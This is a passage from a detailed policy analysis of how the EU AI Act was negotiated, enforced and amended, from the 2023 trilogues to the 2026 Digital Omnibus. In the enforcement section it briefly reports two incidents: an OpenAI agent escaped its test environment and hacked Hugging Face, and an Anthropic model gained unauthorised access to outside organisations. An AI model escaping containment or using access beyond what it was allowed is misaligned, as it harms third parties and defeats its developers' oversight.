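According to the Council of the EU, the presidency told member states in November 2023 that a deal with Parliament was impossible without some form of the assessment, and suggested a "light version". Only public bodies and private providers of services of general interest would have to carry it out. They could skip anything a data-protection assessment already covered, and would notify an authority of the results instead of holding a six-week consultation. The stated aim was to make the duty "relatively light and easy to comply with".

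The officials who narrowed the duty to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment gave compliance cost as a reason, which is the best evidence in the high-risk chapter that cost shaped a safety provision. It doesn't show that DIGITALEUROPE persuaded them, since the Council had never wanted the assessment. The final act requires one from public bodies, private companies providing public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer using AI to rank job applicants does not have to do one.

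The bans also multiplied. The Commission had proposed four, and the act adopted in 2024 has eight. The new ones cover:

- building facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras
- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools
- sorting people by biometric data to infer traits such as religion
- predicting that an individual will commit a crime purely from profiling

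The Council had separately extended the ban on social scoring from public authorities to private companies. According to Pingen (2023), in *EP’s Amendments to the AI Act*, Parliament had wanted to widen several bans and to prohibit most facial recognition in recorded footage, except to prosecute serious crimes with a judge's approval. The presidency offered to treat the practices it would not ban as high-risk, a weaker safeguard than a ban.

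### The exceptions for police

Some of the clearest weakening in the high-risk chapter was unrelated to competitiveness. The 2021 proposal required two people to confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acted on it. The Council allowed governments to waive this requirement for policing, migration and border control. It also wanted to exempt systems in these areas from registration in the public database.

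The presidency defended the exceptions in November 2023, arguing that police forces "must be able to continue to use artificial intelligence in their vital work". When Parliament insisted that a judge approve any use of an unassessed system for public-security reasons, the presidency replied that the Council could not accept this. It agreed to registration, but in a non-public database with less information.

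In this chapter, at least, governments defended their own security powers more firmly than they resisted costs for their companies. The Council secured most of the exceptions for police, but it gave more ground on the duties of private companies, dropping the small-firm exceptions and accepting the impact assessment. Nobody defended the police exceptions by warning of relocation or lost investment.

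### Verdict on each provision

The rule for classifying systems is the hardest to judge as stricter or weaker than Parliament's version. The final act gives providers narrower grounds for an exemption and rules it out for systems that profile people, but it drops Parliament's requirement that providers notify an authority, which would have had to review their reasoning.

| Provision | Final act against the April 2021 proposal | Final act against Parliament's June 2023 text |
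|---|---|---|
| High-risk status for Annex III uses | Weaker: four grounds for exemption | Mixed: narrower grounds, weaker checks |
| List of civilian uses | Stronger: insurance, exam monitoring and patient triage added | Slightly weaker: some essential services missing |
| Credit scoring by small firms | Stronger: exception removed | Unchanged |
| Fundamental-rights impact assessment | Stronger: new duty | Weaker: most private companies exempt |
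| Bans | Stronger: eight instead of four | Weaker: narrower bans, and police may use live facial recognition in some cases |
| Two-person check of biometric matches | Weaker: governments may waive it for police and border control | Weaker, for the same reason |
| Public registration of police systems | Weaker: entries are not public | Weaker, for the same reason |

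## Binding duties or self-regulation for general-purpose models in the EU AI Act

Some governments fought for their companies in the talks on general-purpose models, whereas in the talks on high-risk systems governments defended their police forces more strongly than their companies. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace legal duties for model developers with a code of conduct that would carry no penalties at first, citing European competitiveness as one reason. The duties stayed binding, but several are weaker than those Parliament had approved in June 2023.

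### Parliament's duties and the executives' letter

Parliament put its duties in a new Article 28b, which covered every "foundation model", its term for a general-purpose model. Under the European Parliament's text, a provider had to do the following before release:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law
- examine its training data for suitability and bias
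- test the model extensively during design and development
- limit energy use, once technical standards for this existed
- write documentation for the firms that would build on the model, and register the model in an EU database

Developers of models that generate text or images also had to build in safeguards against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. The article mentioned evaluation "with the involvement of independent experts" only as an example of an appropriate method, so it did not require an outside audit. Its duties were the same for developers of any size and also covered open-source models.

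The executives' letter warning that companies and investors would leave Europe came about two weeks after the vote. According to TIME, one of its organisers was Cédric O, formerly President Emmanuel Macron's secretary of state for the digital economy. By then O advised and part-owned Mistral AI, a Paris start-up founded that spring. Another organiser, Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, was a founding partner of a venture capital firm that had invested in Mistral. Most signatories came from other companies, including large industrial firms such as Siemens and Renault. The signatories argued that Parliament's rules for foundation models would make the EU fall behind the United States, and asked for a law limited to broad principles, with an expert body to apply them.

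### From two tiers to "mandatory self-regulation"

Open-source developers objected to Article 28b for the more practical reason that independent developers lacked the staff and money to comply (Open Future, *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate*, 2023). In July 2023 Open Future, which campaigns for open access to digital resources, joined Hugging Face, GitHub and others in proposing basic duties for all foundation models and further duties for those that well-resourced companies deploy at scale.

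By the trilogue of 24 October, negotiators were close to agreeing on two tiers of this kind, and Parliament had given up uniform rules. The Spanish presidency circulated a draft on 5 November. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, it would require all providers to document their models' abilities and limits and show that they respected copyright. Providers of the most powerful models would also have to register them, assess systemic risks and undergo audits. The Council and Parliament still disagreed about how to define "most powerful". The Council wanted the Commission to set the criteria within 18 months of the act's entry into force, whereas Parliament wanted them in the act itself.

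The draft had lasted four days when France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models in a Council working group on 9 November. Parliament's negotiators walked out of a technical meeting the next day because the presidency no longer had a clear mandate, according to Table.Media's *AI Act: negotiations in technical trilogue canceled* (2023). Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, told the International Association of Privacy Professionals that as they left the room he would have given the act "maybe 0% or 10% chance" of passing (*After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*).

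On 18 November 2023, the governments of Italy, France and Germany circulated a non-paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, that proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Each developer would have to produce a model card, a document covering details such as the number of parameters, intended uses, known limits, studies of bias and security test results. A new governance body could check the cards. Penalties might follow, but only if developers repeatedly broke the code without correcting the breach, and only after an observation period and a study of what had gone wrong.

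Open Future called "mandatory self-regulation" an oxymoron, but the governments accepted one compulsory element, the model card, which was a real concession on disclosure. They rejected immediate penalties, a legal duty to test, and the division of models into two tiers.

They gave two reasons for this. Their competitiveness argument was that Europe needed rules under which "European players can emerge" in the "global race of AI". They also argued that risk lies in how people use AI "rather than in the technology itself". This second argument could be right even if Europe had no AI companies to protect. It works well for hiring software, where the danger depends on how an employer uses the tool, but less well for a model that can help people break into computer networks, because the model has that ability whatever product it is built into.

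### Mistral and Aleph Alpha

Germany's counterpart to Mistral was Aleph Alpha, whose backers included SAP and Bosch (Meyer, 2023, *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*). Its chief executive, Jonas Andrulis, said in October 2023 that "we don't need to regulate foundational technology at all". Germany's economy minister, Robert Habeck, who shared the stage with him, warned that the act might suit very large companies but overwhelm smaller ones such as Aleph Alpha. Cédric O said that month that the act could "kill" Mistral. In early November the French finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, cited Mistral as a promising company and said that "before regulating, we must innovate".

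This episode offers some of the best evidence in the history of the AI Act that a competitiveness argument changed a government's position. Companies objected first, and ministers then repeated their argument and named the companies. Germany's representation in Brussels told TIME that regulating foundation models too much and too early would inhibit innovation, particularly for the companies "at the forefront of developing these systems".

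It is harder to show that the companies' lobbying persuaded the ministers. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wanted rules to "target applications, not infrastructure", and the non-paper makes much the same distinction. But the Commission had already built its 2021 proposal on that distinction, and OpenAI had relied on it in its 2022 paper. Both governments were already spending heavily on domestic AI, so they might have protected Mistral and Aleph Alpha without being asked. Macron had announced €500 million for AI "champions" in June, and Germany was raising its research funding to nearly €1 billion.

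The argument was also a poor fit for the Spanish draft, whose heavier duties would have fallen mainly on the leading developers, most of them American. A European challenger therefore stood to gain from those duties in the short run. By mid-November, Mistral had published one model, with about 7.3 billion parameters. By the usual rule of thumb for training compute, a model of that size would reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold negotiators later chose, only after training on about 230 trillion tokens (10²⁵ / (6 × 7.3 × 10⁹)), far more text than any developer was known to have used.

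Mistral still had reason to worry, because it planned to build much larger models and in November it was unclear where the upper tier would begin. Under the Council's plan, the company might not have found out until 2026. This uncertainty was a good reason to ask for a clear threshold, but a much weaker reason to remove the duties altogether.

On 26 February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which would offer Mistral's newest model on its cloud service and invest about €15 million in the company. Some members of Parliament were furious. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who had helped negotiate the act, suggested that the talk of European champions had been a front for American technology companies. Others asked the Commission whether it had known that Mistral and Microsoft were negotiating.

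Mistral's partnership with Microsoft weakens the claim that lighter rules would give Europe an AI industry independent of American companies. A defender of Mistral could reply that a start-up short of computing power has to rent it from somebody, which was part of the case for sparing it other costs. The partnership doesn't prove that Microsoft was behind Mistral's lobbying, and it can't have affected the wording of the Act, since member states had already approved the final text on 2 February.

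### The competitiveness case for duties

Some critics of the non-paper argued that self-regulation would hurt far more European companies than it helped. Bareis (2023) wrote in *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* that the proposal would shift compliance and liability costs from the biggest AI developers to "thousands of downstream users", including small firms and public agencies.

Suppose a ten-person company builds a tool for ranking job applicants on top of an American model. The tool is high-risk, and the model's developer holds much of the information the company needs to meet its duties. If the developer has no legal duty to share that information, the company has to negotiate for it with very little bargaining power or try to reconstruct it through its own tests, and every other company in its position has to repeat the same work.

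The three governments agreed that developers should give these companies information, and said their codes of conduct would ensure it. The dispute was about whether developers would supply enough without the threat of a fine. Mensch separately objected that rules for models would lead to "US regulatory capture", meaning that large American companies would shape the rules and bear their cost more easily than a start-up could. That is a fair objection to uniform duties like those in Article 28b. Tiered duties largely avoid the problem because the expensive ones fall on the companies best able to pay.

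Neither side published a cost estimate that would allow a direct comparison. The case for duties is stronger when judged by the number of firms affected, since Europe had only a handful of companies developing large models and many more building on them. Those who wanted to protect Mistral could still argue that one successful developer would be worth more to Europe than small savings for thousands of firms.

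The final act requires model providers to give firms that build on their models enough information to understand the models' abilities and limits and to meet their own duties. It also spares most firms that adapt a model from the duties of a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that not every modification or fine-tuning creates a new model with a new provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm normally becomes a provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

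### The compromise and the December agreement

The Commission presented a compromise on 19 November, a day after the non-paper. It replaced "foundation models" with "general-purpose AI models", required model cards, and added monitoring duties for models with systemic risk, initially identified by their training compute. Codes of practice would supply the details, and the text did not mention penalties. TIME described the extra tier as a non-binding code of conduct. Of the texts negotiators used as a basis for talks that autumn, this one came closest to what the three governments wanted.

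Parliament then moved the text back toward binding duties. Voss, a Christian Democrat from Germany, one of the three countries behind the non-paper, said Parliament could not accept it and that even minimum standards would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information. In a discussion paper in late November, Parliament's negotiators argued that an approach "based entirely on self-regulation cannot produce safe AI systems". They asked for technical transparency from all developers, Open Future reported. For models with systemic risk, they wanted binding duties on documentation, internal assessment and testing, cybersecurity, and environmental standards. On 28 November, a group of AI experts warned the German government that dropping foundation models from the Act would be a "historic failure".

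The last trilogue began on 6 December. Negotiators had provisional terms for general-purpose models by early the next morning, according to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*, but police uses of AI then held up the rest of the act. They announced a deal on the full text on the night of 8 to 9 December.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | Non-paper, November 2023 | Final act, 2024 |
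|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Every foundation model | Every foundation model | Every general-purpose model; extra duties for those with systemic risk |
| Documentation | For authorities and firms building on the model; registration in an EU database | A model card | For authorities on request and for firms building on the model; public summary of training content |
| Evaluation | All models; independent experts named as one possible method | No duty to test; card may report test results | Only models with systemic risk, including adversarial testing |
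| Incident reporting | None in Article 28b | None; firms could report breaches of the code | Serious incidents, for models with systemic risk |
| Open-source exemption | None | None mentioned | From documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk |
| Compute threshold | None | None; the three governments opposed tiers | Systemic risk presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Maximum fine | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover | None at first | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

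The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out the duties for all developers. Besides documentation, they need a policy for complying with copyright law and must publish a summary of all the content they trained on. Parliament had wanted the summary to cover only copyrighted material. Article 53 does not require developers to publish anything else. The model cards in the non-paper might have given the public more information, depending on who developers had to make them available to.

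*Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, places extra duties on developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model by up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce risks that may arise from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the model, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model against theft and attack.

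Parliament won the argument about the threshold for systemic risk, because the European Commission's *Article 51* sets it in the act itself. The Commission must adjust the threshold when technology makes it outdated. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets, or will meet, the condition for systemic risk, according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*. The developer may then argue that its model is an exception.

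### Why the duties stayed binding

Parliament could reject the act, and its negotiators had shown that they would walk out of talks. Several political groups in Parliament objected to self-regulation, so the three governments had little hope of finding a majority for it there.

France, Germany and Italy could not block statutory rules in the Council on their own, although Table.Media expected that there would be no qualified majority without them. A qualified majority requires 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. The three countries had about 47% of the population, far more than the 35% needed to block a text, but a blocking minority must also include at least four states, so they needed one more ally. In practice a presidency is very reluctant to outvote the three largest members, which is probably why they came as close as they did to blocking the rules.

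Spain's presidency ended in December and the European elections were due in June 2024, so a failed trilogue could have delayed the act until 2025. This put pressure on all sides, including Parliament, to compromise. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, had already discussed leaving the rules on foundation models to later implementing acts, though Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* quotes him as saying that "delegating is not the desired scenario".

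The terms of the compromise probably mattered at least as much as the votes. With the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, no model that Mistral or Aleph Alpha had released by then was likely to face the expensive duties. The governments had already accepted compulsory model cards, so agreeing to binding documentation was only a small further concession.

They also got some of what they wanted. The final act separates models from the systems built on them, as the non-paper had suggested, and lets developers use a code of practice to show compliance. Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026. The non-paper's request for no sanctions "initially" may have contributed to that one-year delay, though no published record of the negotiations confirms it.

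The non-paper's effect can be judged by comparing the final act with the Spanish draft of 5 November. The act keeps that draft's two tiers and its duty to assess systemic risks, but it replaces registration by developers with a list that the Commission publishes, and it drops outside audits. In its own paper in late November, Parliament asked only for "internal" assessment and testing, so its negotiators had apparently given up on outside audits within about two weeks of the non-paper. That timing makes the loss of the audits the most likely concession to the competitiveness argument. The larger retreat, from duties for every model to duties for the biggest, had already happened in October.

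Macron was still dissatisfied a few days after the agreement, complaining that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented. France held out for several more weeks before joining the unanimous approval on 2 February.

### The code of practice

Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks but does not list those risks or specify how thorough an assessment must be. The code of practice supplies these details. The AI Office appointed independent experts to write it, including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and invited comments from nearly a thousand participants. The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version on 10 July 2025, more than two months late.

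The code's drafters cut the list of risks and later restored part of it. The first draft included large-scale discrimination alongside risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. By the third draft, developers had to assess only four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights were now on a list that developers could choose to consider. Several members of Parliament who had negotiated the act, including Benifei, protested to the Commission that this made part of the law optional. The final code keeps the four compulsory risks but also requires developers to consider a wider set, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, and to identify any that their model poses.

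The final code is stricter on outside evaluation than Article 55 of the act, and arguably than Parliament's Article 28b, which had mentioned independent experts only as an example. The March draft went further, calling for independent assessments of systemic risk before release. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, objected that this and the copyright measures went beyond the act. The final code calls only for independent evaluations of the model itself, so an outsider need not review the developer's whole case that the risks are acceptable. A developer can skip even this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searches for qualified evaluators and cannot find any.

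The copyright chapter lost more. Earlier drafts asked developers to check whether datasets obtained from others respected copyright holders' wishes, but the final version dropped this commitment. It still bars developers from getting around paywalls and requires them to obey the standard file that websites use to turn away automated crawlers. Organisations representing authors, publishers and musicians rejected the outcome, saying it failed to protect their work.

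Technology companies had asked for the changes on outside assessment and copyright, and the timing is consistent with their having influenced the text. But they mostly made the legal argument that a code cannot add duties to a law, which would have justified some of the cuts even if compliance cost nothing. The restoration of the risk list is easier to attribute to legislators, because their complaint was specific and the final wording addresses it.

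Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI as signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Microsoft and Aleph Alpha also signed. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the two European companies that had opposed any regulation of foundation models in 2023, accepted a detailed version of it two years later. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

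Meta refused to sign the code of practice. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. He also said it would slow the development of advanced models in Europe and hold back European companies that wanted to build on them. Bareis had cited the same group of companies in 2023 as a reason to regulate developers. Kaplan's argument depends on developers actually withholding or delaying models, while Bareis's depends on their withholding information.

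Meta must comply with the act even though it refused the code. A developer outside the code must show the European Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Under *Article 101*, the Commission also takes commitments in a code into account when it sets a fine. The act's binding duties are the main difference from the non-paper, under which the code would have been the only obligation.

### Enforcement since August 2026

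The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, order a developer to reduce risks, impose fines, and restrict or recall a model. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and use its formal powers if those are not enough. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

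The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. It asked developers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and raised the possibility of recalls in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

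He was responding to incidents from that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Commission is investigating both developers, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Citing Euronews, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests cover security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

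Some lawyers argue that the act does not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Lawmakers wrote that exemption partly to help innovation. In June 2023, the European Parliament gave this as its reason for exempting research activities, and its negotiators offered the exemption again in their November paper. The Council had also wanted a research exemption.

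The Commission can point out that Article 55 names development as a source of systemic risk and that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that a model built into its developer's own product counts as placed on the market, and that an exception for purely internal uses does not apply to models with systemic risk. None of this settles the status of a model that its developer is still testing and has not released in any form. If the lawyers are right, the exemption will have removed more protection than the non-paper did, although it attracted far less attention.

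The incidents are also evidence against the non-paper's claim that risk lies in applications, because both models caused damage during their developers' tests, before any customer had chosen a use for them.

The investigations are at an early stage. The Commission has to send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply before it can impose a fine. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel the fine or change the amount.

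### Verdict on each provision

The comparison here is with Parliament's text of June 2023.

| Provision | Final act against Parliament's text | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to evaluate and reduce risks | Weaker: only models with systemic risk | Worry about the burden on small and open-source developers; agreed before the non-paper |
| Outside evaluation | Weaker in the act; partly restored by the code | Probably the competitiveness argument: audits disappeared after the three governments objected |
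| Documentation | Slightly weaker: open-source exemption | Open-source developers' limited resources |
| Training data | Mixed: broader public summary and a copyright policy, but no duty to check for bias | Copyright holders' demands explain the gains; the loss is unexplained |
| Safeguards against illegal content | Weaker: no separate duty | Unclear |
| Incident reporting | Stronger: new duty for models with systemic risk | The shift to tiers, which let negotiators add duties for a few developers |
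| Compute threshold | New: sets the limit of the heavier duties | Parliament's demand for criteria in the act itself |
| Fines | Stronger: 3% of turnover instead of 2%, but only from August 2026 | Parliament's refusal of self-regulation; the delay may be a concession |

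## Postponing and reopening the EU AI Act after adoption

The duties on general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were due a year later, but by then the EU had changed the law again. It postponed the high-risk duties by 12 to 16 months, relaxed several other provisions and added two bans.

### The Draghi report

In September 2024, a month after the AI Act entered into force, former European Central Bank president Mario Draghi delivered a report on European competitiveness that the Commission had requested. He argued that excessive regulation "can hinder the competitiveness of EU companies compared to other blocs" (quoted in Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for members of Parliament). Rules that pile up raise compliance costs and keep new firms out of a market. Draghi wanted simpler EU law, with special consideration for small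 and mid-sized companies.

This is the compliance-cost argument applied to EU law as a whole, so it gives little guidance on whether any particular clause of the AI Act costs too much. But its political effect is well documented. The EU's heads of government called for action on the report in October 2024 and for a "simplification revolution" that November, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a press release on the amended act. Since February 2025 the Commission has proposed ten "omnibus" packages to simplify existing laws, on subjects from farming to chemicals. The AI amendment is part of the seventh. The EU would probably have produced a digital omnibus even if no AI company had asked for one.

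### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The first AI text to be dropped was the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission had proposed in September 2022 and lawmakers had never adopted. It was meant to accompany the AI Act, which lets authorities fine companies but gives injured people no right to compensation. To win damages, people normally have to prove that someone was at fault and that this caused the harm, which is difficult when nobody outside the company can see how a system works. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Under certain conditions, courts would also have presumed that a company's breach of duty caused the system's harmful output, unless the company showed otherwise.

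In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the directive because it expected no agreement on it. Axel Voss, who was steering it through Parliament, objected. That same week, US Vice President JD Vance criticised the EU's "excessive" regulation (The Star, *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules*, 2025). The Commission had almost certainly settled its plans before he spoke, so the push for simplification and governments' lack of enthusiasm for the directive explain the withdrawal better than his speech does.

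The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which defenders of the withdrawal could cite, makes producers of defective software, including AI, liable without proof of fault for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. It applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It does not cover other harms, so a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool cannot use it.

### "Stop the clock"

To "stop the clock" is to postpone an adopted law's duties before they begin. The EU did this with its sustainability reporting rules in April 2025. The Polish government, which then held the Council's presidency, suggested doing the same for digital laws, including the AI Act, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons (2025). In June the Commission said it was open to a pause if the tools companies needed to comply were not ready, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI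 Act* (2025).

On 3 July, 46 executives asked the Commission for a two-year pause. They wrote that the EU's complex rules endangered "the development of European champions" and all industries' ability to use AI at the scale global competition required. Until then, most of the lobbying against the act had come from large American technology companies, according to heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*. The executives came from Mistral, but also from companies that mainly use AI or build it into their products, such as Airbus, Lufthansa and Mercedes-Benz.

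A Commission spokesman ruled out a pause the next day, but the Commission proposed one four and a half months later. The letter may have added pressure, but the idea did not originate with it, since Poland and the Commission had already raised it.

The executives wanted to pause the duties on both general-purpose models and high-risk systems, according to The Sun's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules*. The code of practice for general-purpose models came out a week after the letter, and the duties on those models began on time. High-risk systems still had no technical standards, and their duties were postponed. The companies had made the same competitiveness argument about both, so the deciding factor seems to have been whether the compliance tools were ready. The comparison is imperfect because the EU could hardly have amended the law in the four weeks before the duties on general-purpose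 models began.

### Late standards or competitiveness?

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that sets out specific steps for meeting a legal duty. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, for example, but does not specify how to measure accuracy. A company that follows the relevant standard is presumed to comply. Without a standard, the company has to interpret the duty itself and may have to redo the work when one appears. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline.

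In the amending regulation, the European Union gives the late standards as its main reason for the postponement. It also cites missing guidance and governments' slowness in setting up national authorities, and warns of "a significant increase in implementation costs". The Council of the EU's comparison of the drafts shows the same explanation about late standards, word for word, in the Commission's proposal, the Parliament's and Council's positions, and the draft agreement.

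Standards were never compulsory, though, and the Commission could have filled the gap by writing "common specifications", which have a similar legal effect. Public bodies, including the Commission, were therefore to blame for much of the unreadiness, and people who might be harmed by high-risk systems bore the consequences.

Late standards also don't explain much of what the Commission proposed. It estimated that its changes would save companies up to €429.5 million a year. Just over half of that, €222.75 million, would come from abolishing companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI, a duty that did not depend on any technical standard. The new dates for high-risk duties would save between €68 million and €204 million. Niestadt reports that small companies had mostly asked the Commission for guidance and support tools rather than changes to the law, although politicians often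 defend simplification on small companies' behalf.

The lack of ready standards explains the postponement better than competitiveness does, but competitiveness better explains the other relief. The two also reinforced each other. The Commission might have written its own specifications in place of the missing standards if there had been no campaign for simplification. The executives would also have had a much weaker case for delay if the standards had been ready on time.

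There is less evidence that the US government influenced the text. In August 2025 President Donald Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. But the amendment barely changed the duties on general-purpose models, which mostly affect American developers, and it gave the AI Office more power over those developers' products.

### From the proposal to the final text

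The Commission published its proposal, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025. It did not carry out an impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were "technical in nature". The Commission's own guidance calls for an assessment whenever it has a choice between policy options, as it did here. An assessment would have had to weigh the savings against the protection people would lose during the delay.

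The Commission wanted to tie the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards. It would first issue a decision "confirming that adequate measures in support of compliance with Chapter III are available" (William Fry, *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal*, 2025). Companies would then have six months to comply for listed uses such as hiring, and 12 months for AI in regulated products. If no decision came, the duties would begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products (Kennedys, *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*).

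Parliament and the Council made these latest possible dates the fixed start dates. This gave companies certainty, but it ruled out the earlier start that the proposal allowed. For example, if the Commission had confirmed on 1 January 2027 that the tools were ready, the duties for hiring software would have begun on 1 July 2027 under the proposal, five months earlier than they now will.

The trade association CCIA Europe had asked for these exact fixed dates. This is weak evidence that it influenced the outcome, because the dates were already in the proposal and several governments also wanted them fixed. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Denmark welcomed definite deadlines and Ireland called them essential for legal certainty. Business groups were divided, and SME United, which represents small companies, wanted the dates to depend on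 the standards instead.

On most other points, the Council and Parliament moved back toward the original act, proposing to undo many of the Commission's simplifications, according to Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026, and Parliament's committees adopted theirs five days later by 101 votes to 9. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

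| Subject | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Final text, July 2026 | What Parliament and the Council did |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | Six months after the Commission confirms that tools are ready; 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 | Both fixed the date |
| High-risk AI in products, such as lifts | 12 months after confirmation; 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 | Both fixed the date |
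| Marking AI-generated content (systems on the market before August 2026) | By 2 February 2027 | By 2 December 2026 | Parliament won back two months |
| AI literacy | Governments and the Commission promote it; no duty on companies | Companies must take measures to support it | Parliament partly restored the duty |
| Registration of exempted systems | Abolished | Kept, with less information | Both restored it |
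| Machinery | AI Act applies directly | Machinery law will contain the AI requirements instead | Negotiators added this after Parliament sought lighter rules for products |
| Other regulated products | AI Act's duties apply alongside product law | Commission can limit duties that product law already covers equally well | Negotiators added this as a compromise |
| Mid-sized firms | Simpler documentation and more lenient penalties | Much the same | Parliament adjusted the rules on fines |
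| AI Office | Supervises systems built on their provider's own model, and AI in very large platforms | Same, including companies in one group, with exceptions | Council added exceptions, such as police and banks |
| Intimate images without consent; child abuse material | No ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 | Both added a ban on intimate images; the Council's also covered child abuse material |

### What the changes do

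The postponement has a lasting effect because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin stays exempt until its design changes significantly. The 2024 act had the same rule, but the cut-off date for listed uses has moved from August 2026 to December 2027. A company could therefore launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling it without ever meeting the high-risk duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Most software changes often, so many systems will lose the exemption, but providers now have a reason to describe their updates as minor. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

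The public database is one of the few ways to find out which listed systems providers have exempted from the high-risk duties. The EU's data protection authorities opposed abolishing the duty to register these systems, and civil society groups wrote to legislators in February 2026 to defend it. Paul Weiss (2026), a law firm, attributes the duty's restoration to the data protection authorities. Under the restored duty, providers still have to state which ground for exemption they rely on, but no longer have to summarise their reasons or list the countries where they sell the system. The public will be able to see that a provider claims its hiring tool does only preparatory work, but not why. National authorities can still demand the provider's full assessment.

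The Commission described the AI literacy duty as a burden, especially for smaller companies. Estonia replied that AI literacy "is necessary for competitiveness" and suggested that governments help companies meet the duty instead of taking it over. The final text is close to Estonia's suggestion, though companies need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Because companies still have the duty in a softer form, they will save less than the €222.75 million the Commission estimated.

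Manufacturers did better. On 12 March 2026, several business organisations asked for product-safety laws, rather than the AI Act, to govern AI in products those laws already cover. They got this for machinery. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. If the Commission is late again, machinery will be subject only to the narrower AI rules already in that law, such as those on safety components that use machine learning to change their own behaviour. For medical devices, toys and other products, the AI Act still applies, except for any duties the Commission removes because product law already has equivalent ones.

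Legislators also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", the kind of part that can make a product high-risk. AI that only improves convenience or performance no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger people's health or safety.

The relief for mid-sized firms covers companies with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Commission valued it at only €2.5 million a year, but it greatly reduces the maximum fines. For most breaches of the high-risk duties, the maximum is normally €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for mid-sized firms it is now whichever is lower. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum falls from €15 million to €3 million.

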